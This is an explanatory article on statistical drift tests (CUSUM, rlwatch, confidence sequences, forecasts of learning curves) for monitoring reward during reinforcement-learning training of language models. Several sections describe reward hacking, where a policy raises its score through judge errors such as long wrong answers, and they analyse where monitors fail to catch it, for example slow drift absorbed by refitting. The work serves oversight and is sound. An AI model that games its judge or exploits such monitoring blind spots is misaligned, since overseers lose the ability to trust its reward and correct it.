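# Choosing a null hypothesis for drift tests when reward is supposed to rise

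## Why a standard drift test raises an alarm when training works

A drift test is a statistical test that monitors a stream of numbers and raises an alarm when they no longer look as they did before. Factories have used drift tests since the 1950s to catch machines that need adjustment, and software teams use them to notice when a spam filter has become outdated. Every drift test compares the stream with a description of normal behaviour, which in most standard tests is a constant average.

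Engineers who train language models could use the same kind of warning. Many models go through reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, receives a score for each, and changes so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A training run can go wrong without an error message, and the average score is the obvious number to watch. But that average is supposed to rise, so a test that treats a constant average as normal will raise an alarm in every run that goes well.

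### The training loop

The policy is the model being trained. At each training step, it answers a batch of prompts. A program can often check answers to arithmetic or coding problems, but open-ended questions, such as requests for medical advice, rarely have one right answer, so a second language model, called the training judge, scores the responses. That score is the reward.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, describe a common arrangement. Each prompt comes with a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. The judge reads the prompt, the answer and one criterion at a time, and replies true or false. The reward is the total weight of the criteria that the answer meets, divided by the total of the positive weights. If the weights are 5, 3 and 2 and an answer meets the first and last criteria, its reward is 7/10, or 0.7.

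An algorithm then updates the policy. Zhang and colleagues used GRPO, which draws several answers to the same prompt (eight in their experiments), compares their rewards, and adjusts the policy to make the better-scoring answers more probable. *REAL* (2026), a paper on training language models to act as judges, explains the general principle that the objective is to maximise the reward, which also weights the update so that it is larger for high-scoring answers. The loop then repeats with the next batch of prompts. The reward curve shows the judge's average score on each batch, with one number per step.

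### What the standard tests assume

A null hypothesis is a statement about healthy runs that is assumed in a test unless the data contradict it. The flat null is the hypothesis that the mean score does not change. A false alarm is an alarm in a run with no fault. Power is the probability of an alarm when a fault is present, and detection delay is the number of steps from the fault's start to the alarm.

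A test that raises fewer false alarms generally takes longer to detect a real change. In an example from the tutorial *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), one way of running a test detects the change after 60 samples, and an attempt to speed it up produces a false alarm at sample 112. Statisticians usually fix the average time to a false alarm and then look for the test with the shortest delay. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, formally defines the time to a false alarm as an average over streams in which no change ever happens. For a test on the mean score, that is a stream in which the policy never learns anything.

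The best-known test of this kind is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the British statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It keeps a running total:

S_t = max(0, S_(t-1) + x_t − mu0 − k), starting from S_0 = 0

Here x_t is the score at step t, mu0 is the mean under the null hypothesis, and k is an allowance for small deviations. A score that exceeds mu0 by more than k adds to the total S_t, and any lower score subtracts from it. The total cannot fall below zero, so a long run of low scores cannot hide a later rise. The test raises an alarm when S_t exceeds a threshold h. This one-sided version detects only increases, and a version with the signs reversed detects decreases. Increases matter because some of the worst faults in reinforcement learning push the score up.

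*Dealing with Change*, a chapter of the textbook for the data-stream software MOA, suggests setting k to half the size of the change one wants to detect and gives typical thresholds of 3 to 5 standard deviations of the noise.

Two other tests are common in software for data streams. The Page-Hinkley test, a variant of CUSUM, adds up the differences between each value and an expected mean, less a tolerance, and raises an alarm when the sum grows too large. ADWIN keeps a window of recent values and drops the oldest part when its average differs too much from the average of the rest. Both assume a stable mean. *From XAI to MLOps* (2024) describes Page-Hinkley as a check on whether the average remains constant, and MOA describes ADWIN's window as the longest one consistent with no change in the average. *Changepoint Detection as Model Selection* (Grantham, Clarke and Shi, 2026) says that the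 model behind a related form of CUSUM holds "assuming there is no underlying trend".

### A healthy run that sets off the alarm

Suppose a policy starts with a mean score of 0.50, and noise gives the batch average a standard deviation of 0.05. An engineer wants to catch a shift of one standard deviation and follows the usual advice, setting k = 0.025 and h = 0.25. If the mean stayed at 0.50 and the noise were independent and normally distributed, false alarms would be more than 900 steps apart on average.

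Suppose the policy now improves by 0.001 a step, without noise. For the first 25 steps, the gain doesn't exceed the allowance of 0.025, so the total stays at zero. The total then grows by 0.001 at step 26, by 0.002 at step 27, and by 0.001 more at each later step. At m steps past step 25, it equals 0.001 × m(m + 1)/2, which first exceeds 0.25 when m = 22. The alarm therefore comes at step 47, when the mean score has risen to 0.547 and the policy is still improving. In a real run, noise would shift the alarm by some steps, usually to an earlier one, because it can push the total above zero but not below.

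Raising the threshold postpones the alarm but does more harm than good. The table compares the healthy run with one whose mean is flat until a fault suddenly raises it by 0.05.

| Threshold h | Alarm in the healthy run | Mean score by then | Delay in catching a sudden jump of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | step 47 | 0.547 | 11 steps |
| 0.50 | step 57 | 0.557 | 21 steps |
| 2.50 | step 96 | 0.596 | 101 steps |

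Raising the threshold h tenfold delays the alarm in the healthy run by 49 steps and makes the test about nine times slower to catch the jump. For a steady rise of r per step, the alarm comes at roughly k/r + √(2h/r), so the postponement grows with the square root of h, whereas the delay in catching a sudden jump grows in direct proportion to h.

Waiting for the learning curve to level off does not prevent the alarm either. If the score settles at 0.80, every further step adds about 0.275 to the total, which will eventually cross any threshold. Only an allowance of at least 0.30, the whole expected gain, would prevent this, but the test would then miss any fault that raises the score by less than the allowance.

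The engineer could instead reset mu0 to the current mean after each alarm. The test would then raise a new alarm every 47 steps for as long as the improvement lasted, or six alarms as the score rose from 0.50 to 0.80. Some versions of Page-Hinkley use the average of all scores so far as the expected mean. That average lags behind a rising score, so the test still raises an alarm, at step 83 with the same settings.

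CUSUM is working correctly here, since the mean did change and the test detected it. In manufacturing, a slow trend is often the fault the operator wants to catch. Bissell (1984), in *The Performance of Control Charts and Cusums Under Linear Trend*, worked out how long several procedures take to detect one, and *Evaluation of control charts under linear trend* (1991) extended the comparison to more types of chart.

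Slow drift can be a good reason to act. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (2026) studies learners that choose repeatedly among options whose payoffs change. Its detector is built for payoffs that jump between constant levels, but it can still help under slow drift. Once the accumulated shift becomes appreciable, it restarts the learner, whose payoff estimates are by then out of date. In a healthy training run, the same signal only gives an engineer a false alarm to investigate.

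In *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026) ran drift tests while training two small game-playing agents, not a language model. One agent saw a goal colour and sent a message, and the other read the message and moved towards the goal. Training lasted 40,000 episodes, and the researchers changed the reward rule halfway through. Their test, KSWIN, compares the last ten values with a sample of slightly older ones.

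When the researchers applied the standard drift test to the total reward per episode, smoothed over eight episodes, it raised 298 alarms on average before the rule changed. It then detected the change after 104 episodes. On the unsmoothed rewards, it raised no early alarms but detected the change in only one run out of three, more than 18,000 episodes late. The researchers' proposed method tests how sharply the smoothed reward moves from one episode to the next. It reduced the early alarms to about 11 and took 251 episodes to detect the change.

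Learning is probably not the only cause of those 298 alarms. Neighbouring values of an eight-episode average share seven episodes, so they are correlated. Grantham and colleagues warn that this kind of correlation can look like a shift in the mean when there is none. Running the same test on agents that had stopped learning would separate the two causes.

### Four reasons why a score moves

An alarm on the mean score has little use because it does not identify a particular problem. If we treat an answer's score as its real quality plus the judge's error, the batch average depends on which prompts are in the batch, which answers the policy writes, and how the judge scores them. A rise from 0.50 to 0.54 can happen in four ways.

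- **Better answers.** The policy has learned something, and the average quality of its answers is 0.04 higher. This is the only one of the four that anybody wants.
- **Exploitation.** The policy raises its score through the judge's errors and not through better answers. The usual name for this is reward hacking.
- **Judge change.** The judge gives a different score to the same answer, for instance because someone has edited its instructions or the provider has replaced the model behind the same name.
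- **A changed mix of prompts.** If the policy scores 0.70 on easy prompts and 0.30 on hard ones, a batch with equal numbers of each averages 0.50. A batch with 60% easy prompts averages 0.54, although neither the policy nor the judge has changed.

Exploitation is the hardest of these to see in the reward curve, because training reinforces it in the same way as real improvement. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from training on factual questions, where an answer earned a reward of 1 if the judge marked it correct and 0 otherwise. The paper notes that weaker judges may mark very long wrong answers as correct, and the policy then learns to write them. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical course of events. Early in training, high reward goes together with real quality. Stronger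 optimisation then pushes the policy towards unusual answers that were rare in the judge's own training, and for these answers reward no longer tracks quality. The reward curve may keep rising through both phases.

GRPO uses only the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt, so if the judge becomes more lenient by the same amount on every answer, the reward curve jumps but the policy updates stay the same. To measure how easily verdicts change, Zhang and colleagues had judges assess the same answers under conservative, neutral and permissive instructions, and counted how often the verdict stayed the same under all three. Scores from 0 to 10 were more stable than true-or-false verdicts in seven of eight settings.

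The mix of prompts can shift unintentionally. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) points out that a large dataset read in order may have an internal structure that produces gradual change, even though the task stays the same.

Research on data streams distinguishes real drift, where the rule that connects inputs to outputs changes, from virtual drift, where only the inputs change. A judge's input is a prompt with an answer and its output is a score, so a judge change is a real drift and the other three are all virtual. This distinction does not help much here because it puts better answers and exploitation in the same category, although they are the best and arguably the worst reasons for a rising score.

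### What a better null hypothesis has to do

Any replacement for the flat null must stay true while the policy improves and become false under the fault the engineer wants to catch. The flat null fails the first condition. A null hypothesis that the mean score lies between 0 and 1 meets the first condition but fails the second, because no fault can make it false. Whether a null meets the second condition depends on the fault, so a baseline that detects judge changes may miss exploitation.

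CUSUM can stay as it is. According to MOA, its input can be forecast errors, and *NOMAD* (2025), which describes a system for choosing among models on a data stream, applies Page-Hinkley to such errors. The engineer does have to change the quantity they expect to stay constant, and there are three main candidates.

The forecast residual is the observed score minus the score that a learning curve, fitted to earlier data or other runs, predicts for that step. Its null hypothesis is that the run follows the prediction apart from noise. The judge gap is the training judge's mean score minus a frozen judge's mean score on the same answers. The frozen judge is a second model with fixed weights, prompt and settings, and the null hypothesis is that the gap stays the same. The third candidate uses probes, which are fixed, stored answers that the training judge rescores at intervals. Its null hypothesis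 is that their scores do not change.

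## Alarms on the reward curve itself: rlwatch and one-sided tests

An engineer can keep monitoring the reward curve but change the rule that triggers the alarm. rlwatch, a small monitoring tool, flags rises that go on suspiciously long. A family of older, one-sided statistical tests ignores rises altogether.

### Fifty moves in the same direction

rlwatch is an open-source Python library that reads the metrics of a reinforcement learning run and sends the engineer a message when something looks wrong. Most of its detectors look for sudden failures, such as a policy that has begun to repeat itself. According to rlwatch's *Detectors* page, the detector for reward hacking raises an alarm when the variance of the rewards exceeds three times its baseline, or when the rewards split into two clusters. Slow exploitation may do neither, so another detector watches the mean.

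rlwatch's *Reward mean drift* page gives the rule. The detector ignores the first 50 steps, which is its warm-up period. It then counts how many times in a row the mean reward has moved in the same direction, and issues a warning when the count reaches 50 and the total change exceeds 0.1. One move the other way resets the count. These three numbers are defaults that the user can change.

The detector has a warm-up because the developer expects the reward to climb early in training. The documentation suggests a warm-up of 100 or 200 steps if the healthy climb lasts longer, and recommends turning the detector off if the reward is designed to keep rising. Unlike most of the other detectors, this one never issues a critical alert, because a long rise may be exploitation or ordinary learning. The documentation says "The detector can't tell the difference," and advises the engineer to read the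 policy's answers.

A warm-up solves the problem only if learning ends before the warm-up does. The healthy run in the previous section climbed from 0.50 to 0.80 over 300 steps. A warm-up long enough to cover that climb would also cover any exploitation that began and levelled off during it.

### The alarm responds to smoothness

In that healthy run, the mean rose by 0.001 a step and the noise in each batch average had a standard deviation of 0.05. At that rate, fifty moves would add only 0.05 to the score, so the rule needs about 100 upward moves in a row before the total change passes 0.1.

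With independent noise of that size, this will never happen in practice. If the policy were not improving, 50 upward moves in a row would require 51 independent scores to arrive in increasing order, which has a probability of 1/51!, or less than one in 10^66. A gain of 0.001 a step improves the odds, but they remain worse than one in 10^50, and 100 upward moves in a row are far less likely. For an even chance of 100, the noise would have to be roughly 170 times smaller, which would take about 30,000 times as many answers in each batch.

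Smoothing has the same effect with no drawback. Suppose the engineer gives the tool a moving average of the last w scores. At each step, the newest score enters the average and the score from w steps earlier drops out, so the average rises whenever the newest score is higher. In the healthy run, the newest score is higher by 0.001 × w on average, and the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of about 0.07. The table shows the results once every score in the average comes from the steady climb.

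| Steps averaged | Chance that the next move is up | Chance of 100 upward moves in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no smoothing) | 51% | practically zero |
| 100 | 92% | 1 in 3,600 |
| 150 | 98.3% | 18% |
| 200 | 99.8% | 79% |

The policy is equally healthy in all four rows. Only the smoothing differs, and changing it raises the chance of a warning from nearly zero to 79%.

In another run, the policy might not improve at all but find a flaw in the judge that raises every score by 0.2 at once. On the raw curve, this is a single large move, which the rule ignores. In a 200-step average, the jump becomes a rise of 0.001 a step for 200 steps. The newest score exceeds the one it replaces by 0.2 on average, as in the healthy run, and the chance of 100 upward moves in a row is again 79%. Because the warning is equally likely in both runs, it doesn't help the engineer tell them apart.

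### Testing only for falls

Learning pushes the score up, so another option is to ignore increases and raise an alarm only when the score falls. The methods come from research on classifiers and simulated robots, so they provide statistical tools but no evidence about how language models behave in training.

CUSUM can test for falls in reward, but its expected mean has to rise as the policy improves. If the expected mean stays at the starting value of 0.50, reward can climb to 0.80 and then fall to 0.60 without an alarm.

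*Learning with Drift Detection* (Gama, Medas and colleagues, 2004) introduced the Drift Detection Method, a test with a moving baseline of this kind. A classifier labels examples one at a time and is told the right answer after each. The method relies on a learning theory result that the classifier's error rate falls as it sees more examples, provided the source of the examples stays the same. The null hypothesis is therefore that the error rate does not increase, which remains true while the classifier is learning successfully.

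After i examples, the method computes the error rate so far, p, and its standard deviation, s = √(p(1 − p)/i). It stores p and s from when their sum was lowest as p_min and s_min. It issues a warning when p + s reaches p_min + 2 × s_min and declares a drift when p + s reaches p_min + 3 × s_min. The classifier then retrains from scratch on only the examples since the warning.

Suppose a classifier has made 20% errors over 1,000 examples, its best record so far. Then s_min is 0.0126 and the drift level is 0.238. If the error rate on new examples jumps to 50%, the method detects drift after about 93 more examples. After 10,000 examples at 20%, it would need about 270, because the new errors are averaged over a longer history.

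Gama and colleagues tried the method on eight artificial datasets with known changes and three kinds of classifier. On one dataset, it cut a neural network's final error from 35.1% to 0.2%. The simplest classifier gained little, and did slightly worse on some datasets. On census data from a single point in time, where the right answers should not change, the method never signaled drift while a decision tree learned.

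On a reward curve, the method would treat one minus the score as the error, and averaging over every score since the start would become a serious weakness. At step 300 of the healthy run, the current score is 0.80 but the average is only 0.65. If the score suddenly fell to 0.70, each new score would still raise the average, and the test would register an improvement. An engineer would need to use a short window of recent scores instead.

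### A tolerance, checked at every step

Small falls may not be worth an alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, test a trained classifier that does not change while it is in use. Its risk is its expected loss, for instance its error rate. The null hypothesis is:

risk on new data ≤ risk on the original data + tolerance

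The test calculates an upper bound on the original risk from a fixed sample. It also calculates a lower bound on the new risk and updates it as labelled examples arrive. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance. In one simulation, the tolerance was 0.05 and the original sample had 1,000 examples, which put the upper bound about 0.025 above the measured error. An alarm therefore required strong evidence that the error had risen by about 0.075.

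Podkopaev and Ramdas also trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits, then gave it distorted ones. With a tolerance of 10 percentage points, only shifting the digits across the image was consistently harmful. Blurring the images and drawing zigzags over them visibly changed the data, but the test correctly treated both as harmless.

An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value at one sample size chosen in advance. If it is recalculated after every batch, the chance that it misses at least once rises above 5%. Podkopaev and Ramdas demonstrated this on 1,000 simulated streams, using an ordinary lower bound with a permitted error rate of 10%. The bound stayed within that rate when they checked it once, but soon exceeded it when they checked continuously.

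Their solution is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that all contain the true value at the same time with a stated probability. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, explain that an experimenter can then stop at any time, for any reason, without losing the guarantee. In the drift test, the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below the chosen level, however long monitoring lasts.

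The price is wider intervals. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, give a formula for normally distributed data with a standard deviation of 1:

half-width = 1.7 × √((log log(2t) + 0.72 log(10.4/α))/t)

Here t is the number of observations and α is the permitted error probability. With 1,000 observations and α = 0.05, the half-width is 0.130, compared with 0.062 for an ordinary interval, so the test can raise an alarm only after a larger fall.

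For data that drift over time, Podkopaev and Ramdas apply the null hypothesis to the average risk since monitoring began. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, extend this approach to classifiers that keep changing, a setting closer to reinforcement learning. Their test compares the average risk of the classifier's successive versions with the risk of the starting model. In one experiment, they made an image classifier adapt too fast, and within a few steps it assigned every image to the same class. The test, with a tolerance of 0.2, raised an alarm shortly afterwards.

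A late collapse would be harder to catch than this early one. Suppose the score in the healthy run, with a reference score of 0.50 and a tolerance of 0.05, dropped from 0.80 to zero at step 300. The average since the start would take another 134 steps to fall below 0.45. Until then, the null hypothesis would still be true, so even a perfect test would not raise an alarm.

*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses a null hypothesis that requires the expected loss to stay below a limit at every step, rather than on average. A drop in reward to zero would violate this null at once, but a drop from 0.80 to 0.50 would not unless the engineer had tightened the limit as the policy improved.

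### Waiting until training has ended

Greenberg and Mannor (2021), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, test whether a reinforcement learning agent's rewards have fallen, but only after training. In a summary of the paper, Greenberg describes training the agent, freezing it, testing it and then deploying it. The test period supplies thousands of recorded episodes in which the agent worked properly, and the null hypothesis is that new episodes come from the same distribution.

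Rewards within an episode are correlated, and some moments are much noisier than others. The test therefore weights the mean using the inverse of the rewards' covariance matrix, so noisy moments generally count for less. Greenberg and Mannor prove that no test with the same false-alarm rate has more power if the rewards are normally distributed and the fall is equal at every moment. To set the threshold, they draw whole episodes at random from the recordings, string them together into simulated healthy runs, and choose the value at which 5% of those runs raise an alarm.

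They trained agents on three simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, running as a two-dimensional cheetah and walking as a humanoid. They then changed the environment, for instance by raising the penalty for each movement. The false alarm rate stayed close to the intended 5% per run of 30 or 50 episodes. The new tests detected the higher movement penalties in every run, usually within a few episodes, while CUSUM and a test on the simple mean usually missed them. For the pendulum, the simple mean did not show a fall even when the movement penalty had tripled.

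Greenberg and Mannor test an agent that no longer learns, so in an unchanged environment its expected reward is constant and the flat null is true. During training, a threshold set from recorded episodes would be out of date by the time the engineer used it, because those episodes would come from earlier, weaker versions of the policy.

A test for falls can sometimes detect a change that raises total reward. When they shortened the pendulum's pole, the total reward sometimes rose, yet the weighted test still raised an alarm because rewards fell at the moments with the most weight. This requires many rewards per episode, so it wouldn't work with a judge that gives only one overall score per answer.

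### What a test for falls can detect

If the baseline rises with the policy's reward, a test for drops can detect a policy that has collapsed and now produces useless answers, as long as the judge scores them low. It can also detect a judge that has become harsher or a batch with more hard prompts.

Continued learning limits how long a test has to detect a drop in the score. If a judge becomes harsher by 0.05 all at once while the policy gains 0.001 a step, the score returns to its old level after 50 steps. If the judge instead becomes harsher gradually, by less than 0.001 a step, the mean score never falls.

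Exploitation pushes the score up, so a test for falls has no power against it. A simple test for a fall in the batch average might have a false-alarm rate of 5%. If exploitation raises the mean by one standard error, the chance of an alarm drops to 0.4%, so an alarm is less likely in the faulty run than in one where nothing has changed. In later experiments with medical and science questions, the reward rose in some runs while the quality of the answers fell.

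A drift test can keep its guarantee against false alarms and still miss a policy that is exploiting the judge. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) adapts Podkopaev and Ramdas's test to cases where the right answers are unknown. A second model estimates which of the classifier's outputs have large errors, much as a training judge estimates which answers are bad. The false-alarm guarantee requires that good outputs flagged as bad do not become more common. Exploitation produces the opposite mistake, bad answers that the judge scores as good, which this condition does not rule out.

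## Predicting the reward curve: the ScaleRL runs and later tests of the forecast

An engineer can't recognise a score that is too high without knowing what a healthy score would be at that point in training. A forecast of the learning curve can supply that number. The forecast residual, the difference between the observed and predicted scores, should then stay near zero however much the policy improves.

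This works only if training runs are predictable. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study whether they are. (A GPU-hour is one hour of computing on one of the chips that train language models.) They combined the best settings they found into a training recipe called ScaleRL, then tested how well the early part of a run predicts the rest.

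### A curve with a ceiling

Most of their runs used maths problems, where a program checks the final answer. The score is the pass rate, or the share of answers that are correct. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, it follows an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid:

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

C is the compute used so far, in GPU-hours, and R(C) is the expected score at that point. Four numbers set the shape:

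- R0 is the score before training.
- A is the ceiling, which the score approaches but never reaches.
- Cmid is the compute at which the policy has made half of its total gain.
- B is the steepness. With a larger B, more of the gain comes in a narrow range around Cmid.

With R0 = 0.30, A = 0.61, B = 2 and Cmid = 4,000, the total possible gain is 0.31. At 4,000 GPU-hours, the policy has achieved half of that gain and scores 0.455. At 8,000, Cmid/C is 0.5 and its square is 0.25, so the policy has achieved 1/1.25, or 80%, of the gain and scores 0.548. At 16,000, it has achieved 94% and scores 0.592. The first 8,000 GPU-hours add 0.248 to the score, and the next 8,000 add only 0.044. These parameter values are realistic, since Khatri and colleagues report A = 0.610, B = 1.92 and Cmid = 2,542 for their standard recipe.

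They also tried a power law, the usual choice for predicting pretraining performance. When both curves were fitted to one long run between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, the power law predicted a ceiling of 1.0, or every answer correct, while the sigmoid predicted 0.645. The run levelled off near 0.65.

### Scores on held-out prompts

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to pass rates on held-out prompts rather than to the training reward, because a long run goes through the training prompts several times. Before training, they set aside 1,000 of about 53,000 maths prompts. Every 100 steps, the policy generated 16 answers to each held-out prompt, and the average pass rate gave one point on the curve.

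The training reward would also be misleading because ScaleRL permanently drops a prompt once the policy answers it correctly at least 90% of the time. Suppose the policy passes half of the prompts 95% of the time and the other half 25% of the time, for an average of 0.60. When the recipe drops the easy half, the average falls to 0.25, although the policy is no worse. The score on a fixed set of held-out prompts doesn't have this problem, because the mix of prompts stays the same.

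Each check requires 16,000 answers. The standard recipe produces 768 answers a step, or 76,800 between checks, so the forecast adds about a fifth to the answers the policy has to generate. In a run with a training judge, the judge would also have to score all the extra answers.

The fits leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when the score climbs fast and almost in a straight line. In the medium-sized experiments, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve up to 8,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 16,000. In the largest, they fitted it up to 50,000 and let the run continue to 100,000. In both cases, the later scores stayed close to the predicted curve. In the largest run, starting the fit at 1,500 or at 5,000 GPU-hours gave the same ceiling of 0.645.

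The ceiling, A, varied more when a run was repeated. Three independent runs of the same recipe gave values that varied by up to 0.015 either way, so Khatri and colleagues treat 0.02 as the margin of error.

Some recipes did not follow a curve for long. A version based on GRPO became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as more and more answers were cut off at the length limit. In runs of this size, once 10% to 15% of answers were cut off, performance usually declined and did not recover without intervention. In such a run, the score would fall below the forecast even if it were still well above its starting value, so the forecast provides the rising baseline that a test for falls needs.

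### From a forecast to an alarm

Khatri and colleagues use the curve to compare recipes without running each one to the end. An engineer could turn it into a drift test in four steps:

1. Choose an early window, such as 1,500 to 8,000 GPU-hours, and read a sample of answers to confirm that the run was healthy during it.
2. Measure R0 before training, then find the A, B and Cmid that best fit the scores in the window. Khatri and colleagues tried 71 values of A and 100 of Cmid, found the best B for each pair, and kept the combination with the smallest squared errors.
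3. At each later checkpoint, calculate R(C) and subtract it from the observed score.
4. Add up the residuals with CUSUM, using an expected mean of zero.

The settings depend on the noise. With 16,000 independent answers to a fixed set of prompts, sampling noise gives the average pass rate a standard deviation of at most √(0.25/16,000), or about 0.004. By the usual advice, the allowance is then 0.002 and the threshold 0.02. In the early ScaleRL experiments, 1,000 steps took about 1,500 GPU-hours, so checkpoints taken every 100 steps would be about 150 GPU-hours apart. The window would contain about 43 checkpoints, and the forecast from 8,000 to 16,000 GPU-hours would cover about 53 more.

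### Why the residuals are not independent

Ordinary CUSUM settings assume that deviations are independent, but forecast residuals all share the error in the fitted curve. If noise in the early window makes the fitted ceiling slightly too low, every later residual is slightly too high, and the errors add up instead of cancelling out.

The effect is easiest to calculate for a flat curve. Suppose an engineer estimates a constant mean from m scores with noise variance σ², then adds up the next k residuals. The variance of the total is:

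k × σ² × (1 + k/m)

The first factor, k × σ², is the variance that independent noise would give. The extra k/m comes from the error in the estimated mean, which enters the sum k times. With m = 43 and k = 53, the variance is 2.2 times what it would be under independent noise, and the standard deviation is 1.5 times. Fitting a sigmoid increases the variance further, because the engineer has to estimate three parameters and extrapolate beyond the data.

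Ciuperca (2012), in *Two tests for sequential detection of a change-point in a nonlinear model*, works out a test for this situation. It fits a curve to the first m observations, adds up the later residuals, and raises an alarm when the total, positive or negative, exceeds a boundary that widens over time:

c × σ × √m × (1 + k/m) × (k/(k + m))^γ

The engineer chooses γ between 0 and 0.5, and a larger value makes the test more sensitive to changes that come soon after monitoring begins. The critical value c sets the false-alarm rate. In a straight-line model, c depends only on the inputs, but with a curve it also depends on the curve's shape and on its true parameters, which the engineer doesn't know.

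Ciuperca simulated data from a growth curve that levels off, and doubled both of the curve's parameters 25 observations into monitoring. The test detected the change in every stream, but the change was large. The false-alarm rate was set at 5%, and the actual rate was below 1%.

A second version of the test sets its critical values by bootstrapping the data. As monitoring continues without an alarm, the procedure fits the curve to all the data so far, then resamples the remaining errors at random to build many artificial streams in which nothing changes. It sets the critical value so that only 5% of these streams would exceed it. The critical value therefore reflects the noise in this particular run. Ciuperca proves that, as the early window grows, both versions reach the intended false-alarm rate and detect a lasting change with near certainty.

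Forty-three checkpoints may be too few for that guarantee to be useful. The proof also assumes that the inputs keep averaging out to the same values. They did in the simulations, which drew observations from random places along the curve. But compute only increases during a training run, so later checkpoints never revisit the early part of the curve.

The proof also assumes that the noise at one checkpoint is independent of the noise at the next, but a policy that is temporarily ahead of its curve will probably still be ahead 100 steps later. In *Fast Online Changepoint Detection*, Ghezzi, Rossi and Trapani (2024) handle correlated noise in straight-line models by using the long-run variance, which includes the correlation between neighbouring errors, to set the width of the boundary. If each error carried over half of the previous one, for example, the long-run variance would be three times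 the ordinary variance, and the boundary would have to be about 1.7 times as wide. The bootstrap above would miss this correlation because it draws single errors at random, which breaks up their sequence.

Ghezzi and colleagues also show that no single γ is fastest for both early and late changes. They therefore run the test with several values of γ at once and raise an alarm when any version crosses its boundary, using critical values that control the overall false-alarm rate. This approach would suit a training run, since an engineer rarely knows in advance when exploitation will begin.

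### How refitting hides slow drift

The early window becomes less useful as the run moves away from it, which is a reason to refit the forecast from time to time. Ciuperca suggests treating a long stretch without an alarm as part of the healthy history. This is sensible for sudden changes, but a slow change can become part of that history before the test detects it.

Suppose exploitation adds 0.001 to the score at every checkpoint, and the engineer refits the curve every ten checkpoints. If each refit brings the forecast up to the current score, the residual never exceeds 0.01. With the original curve, the residual would reach 0.05 after 50 checkpoints.

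An engineer can avoid this by keeping the original forecast and plotting it beside the refitted one. If the two diverge, either the original fit was poor or the run has drifted, and either is a good reason to read some of the model's answers.

### What the margin on the ceiling hides

The margin of 0.02 on A limits how small a fault the test can detect. In the worked example, the forecast ceiling is 0.61, but a healthy run's ceiling could be anywhere from 0.59 to 0.63. The table shows the score at 16,000 GPU-hours in several cases, with B and Cmid unchanged.

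| What happens | Score at 16,000 GPU-hours | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy run, ceiling 0.61 as forecast | 0.592 | 0 |
| Healthy run, ceiling 0.59 | 0.573 | −0.019 |
| Healthy run, ceiling 0.63 | 0.611 | +0.019 |
| Ceiling 0.61, and a fault adds 0.01 | 0.602 | +0.010 |
| Ceiling 0.61, and a fault adds 0.05 | 0.642 | +0.050 |

A fault that adds 0.01 leaves the score within the range of healthy runs, but one that adds 0.05 puts it well above that range.

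The same is true of the accumulated residuals. If the engineer sets CUSUM for sampling noise alone, with an allowance of 0.002 and a threshold of 0.02, a healthy run with a ceiling of 0.63 triggers an alarm at the second checkpoint after 8,000 GPU-hours. To prevent this, the engineer has to raise the allowance to about 0.019. A shift of 0.01 then adds nothing to the total, unless the run was already near the top of the margin. A sudden shift of 0.05 adds 0.031 and triggers the alarm at once, or one checkpoint later if the run's true ceiling was only 0.59.

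Sampling 64 answers per prompt instead of 16 reduces the sampling noise from 0.004 to 0.002. It doesn't reduce the 0.02 margin on A, which comes from differences between runs rather than errors in measuring a single run.

The table is slightly too pessimistic if the curve is fitted to the run's own early scores, because any error in A must then be offset by errors in B and Cmid that keep the curve close to those scores. For example, a curve with A = 0.63, B = 1.77 and Cmid = 4,280 also gives 0.455 at 4,000 GPU-hours and 0.548 at 8,000. It stays within 0.007 of the original curve throughout the early window, but predicts 0.601 at 16,000 instead of 0.592. That gap of 0.009 is about half the one in the table, but still enough to hide a fault of 0.01.

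### A straight line fits the early scores too

So far, the engineer has known that the curve is a sigmoid and has only had to estimate its parameters. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested that assumption in a study from the University of California, Berkeley, published in October 2026. They compared the sigmoid with a simpler curve, which is a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute:

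R(C) = R0 + B_lin × log(C/Cref)

In this log-linear curve, each doubling of compute adds the same amount to the score, which has no ceiling. Cref is the compute at which the line passes through the starting score, and B_lin is the slope.

Cheng and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3-14B once on maths problems and once on a mixture of maths and coding. They fitted a sigmoid and a log-linear curve to benchmark scores up to step 200, then continued training to step 350, by which point they had used nearly twice as much compute as at step 200. Up to step 200, the two curves were often almost indistinguishable. On the 2024 problems from AIME, a maths competition, the sigmoid explained 98.1% of the variation in the maths run's scores and the log-linear curve explained 98.2%.

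The log-linear and sigmoid forecasts diverged after step 200. The maths run stayed closer to the log-linear curve. The mixed run levelled off, so the sigmoid predicted its average score better, and the log-linear curve increasingly overestimated it.

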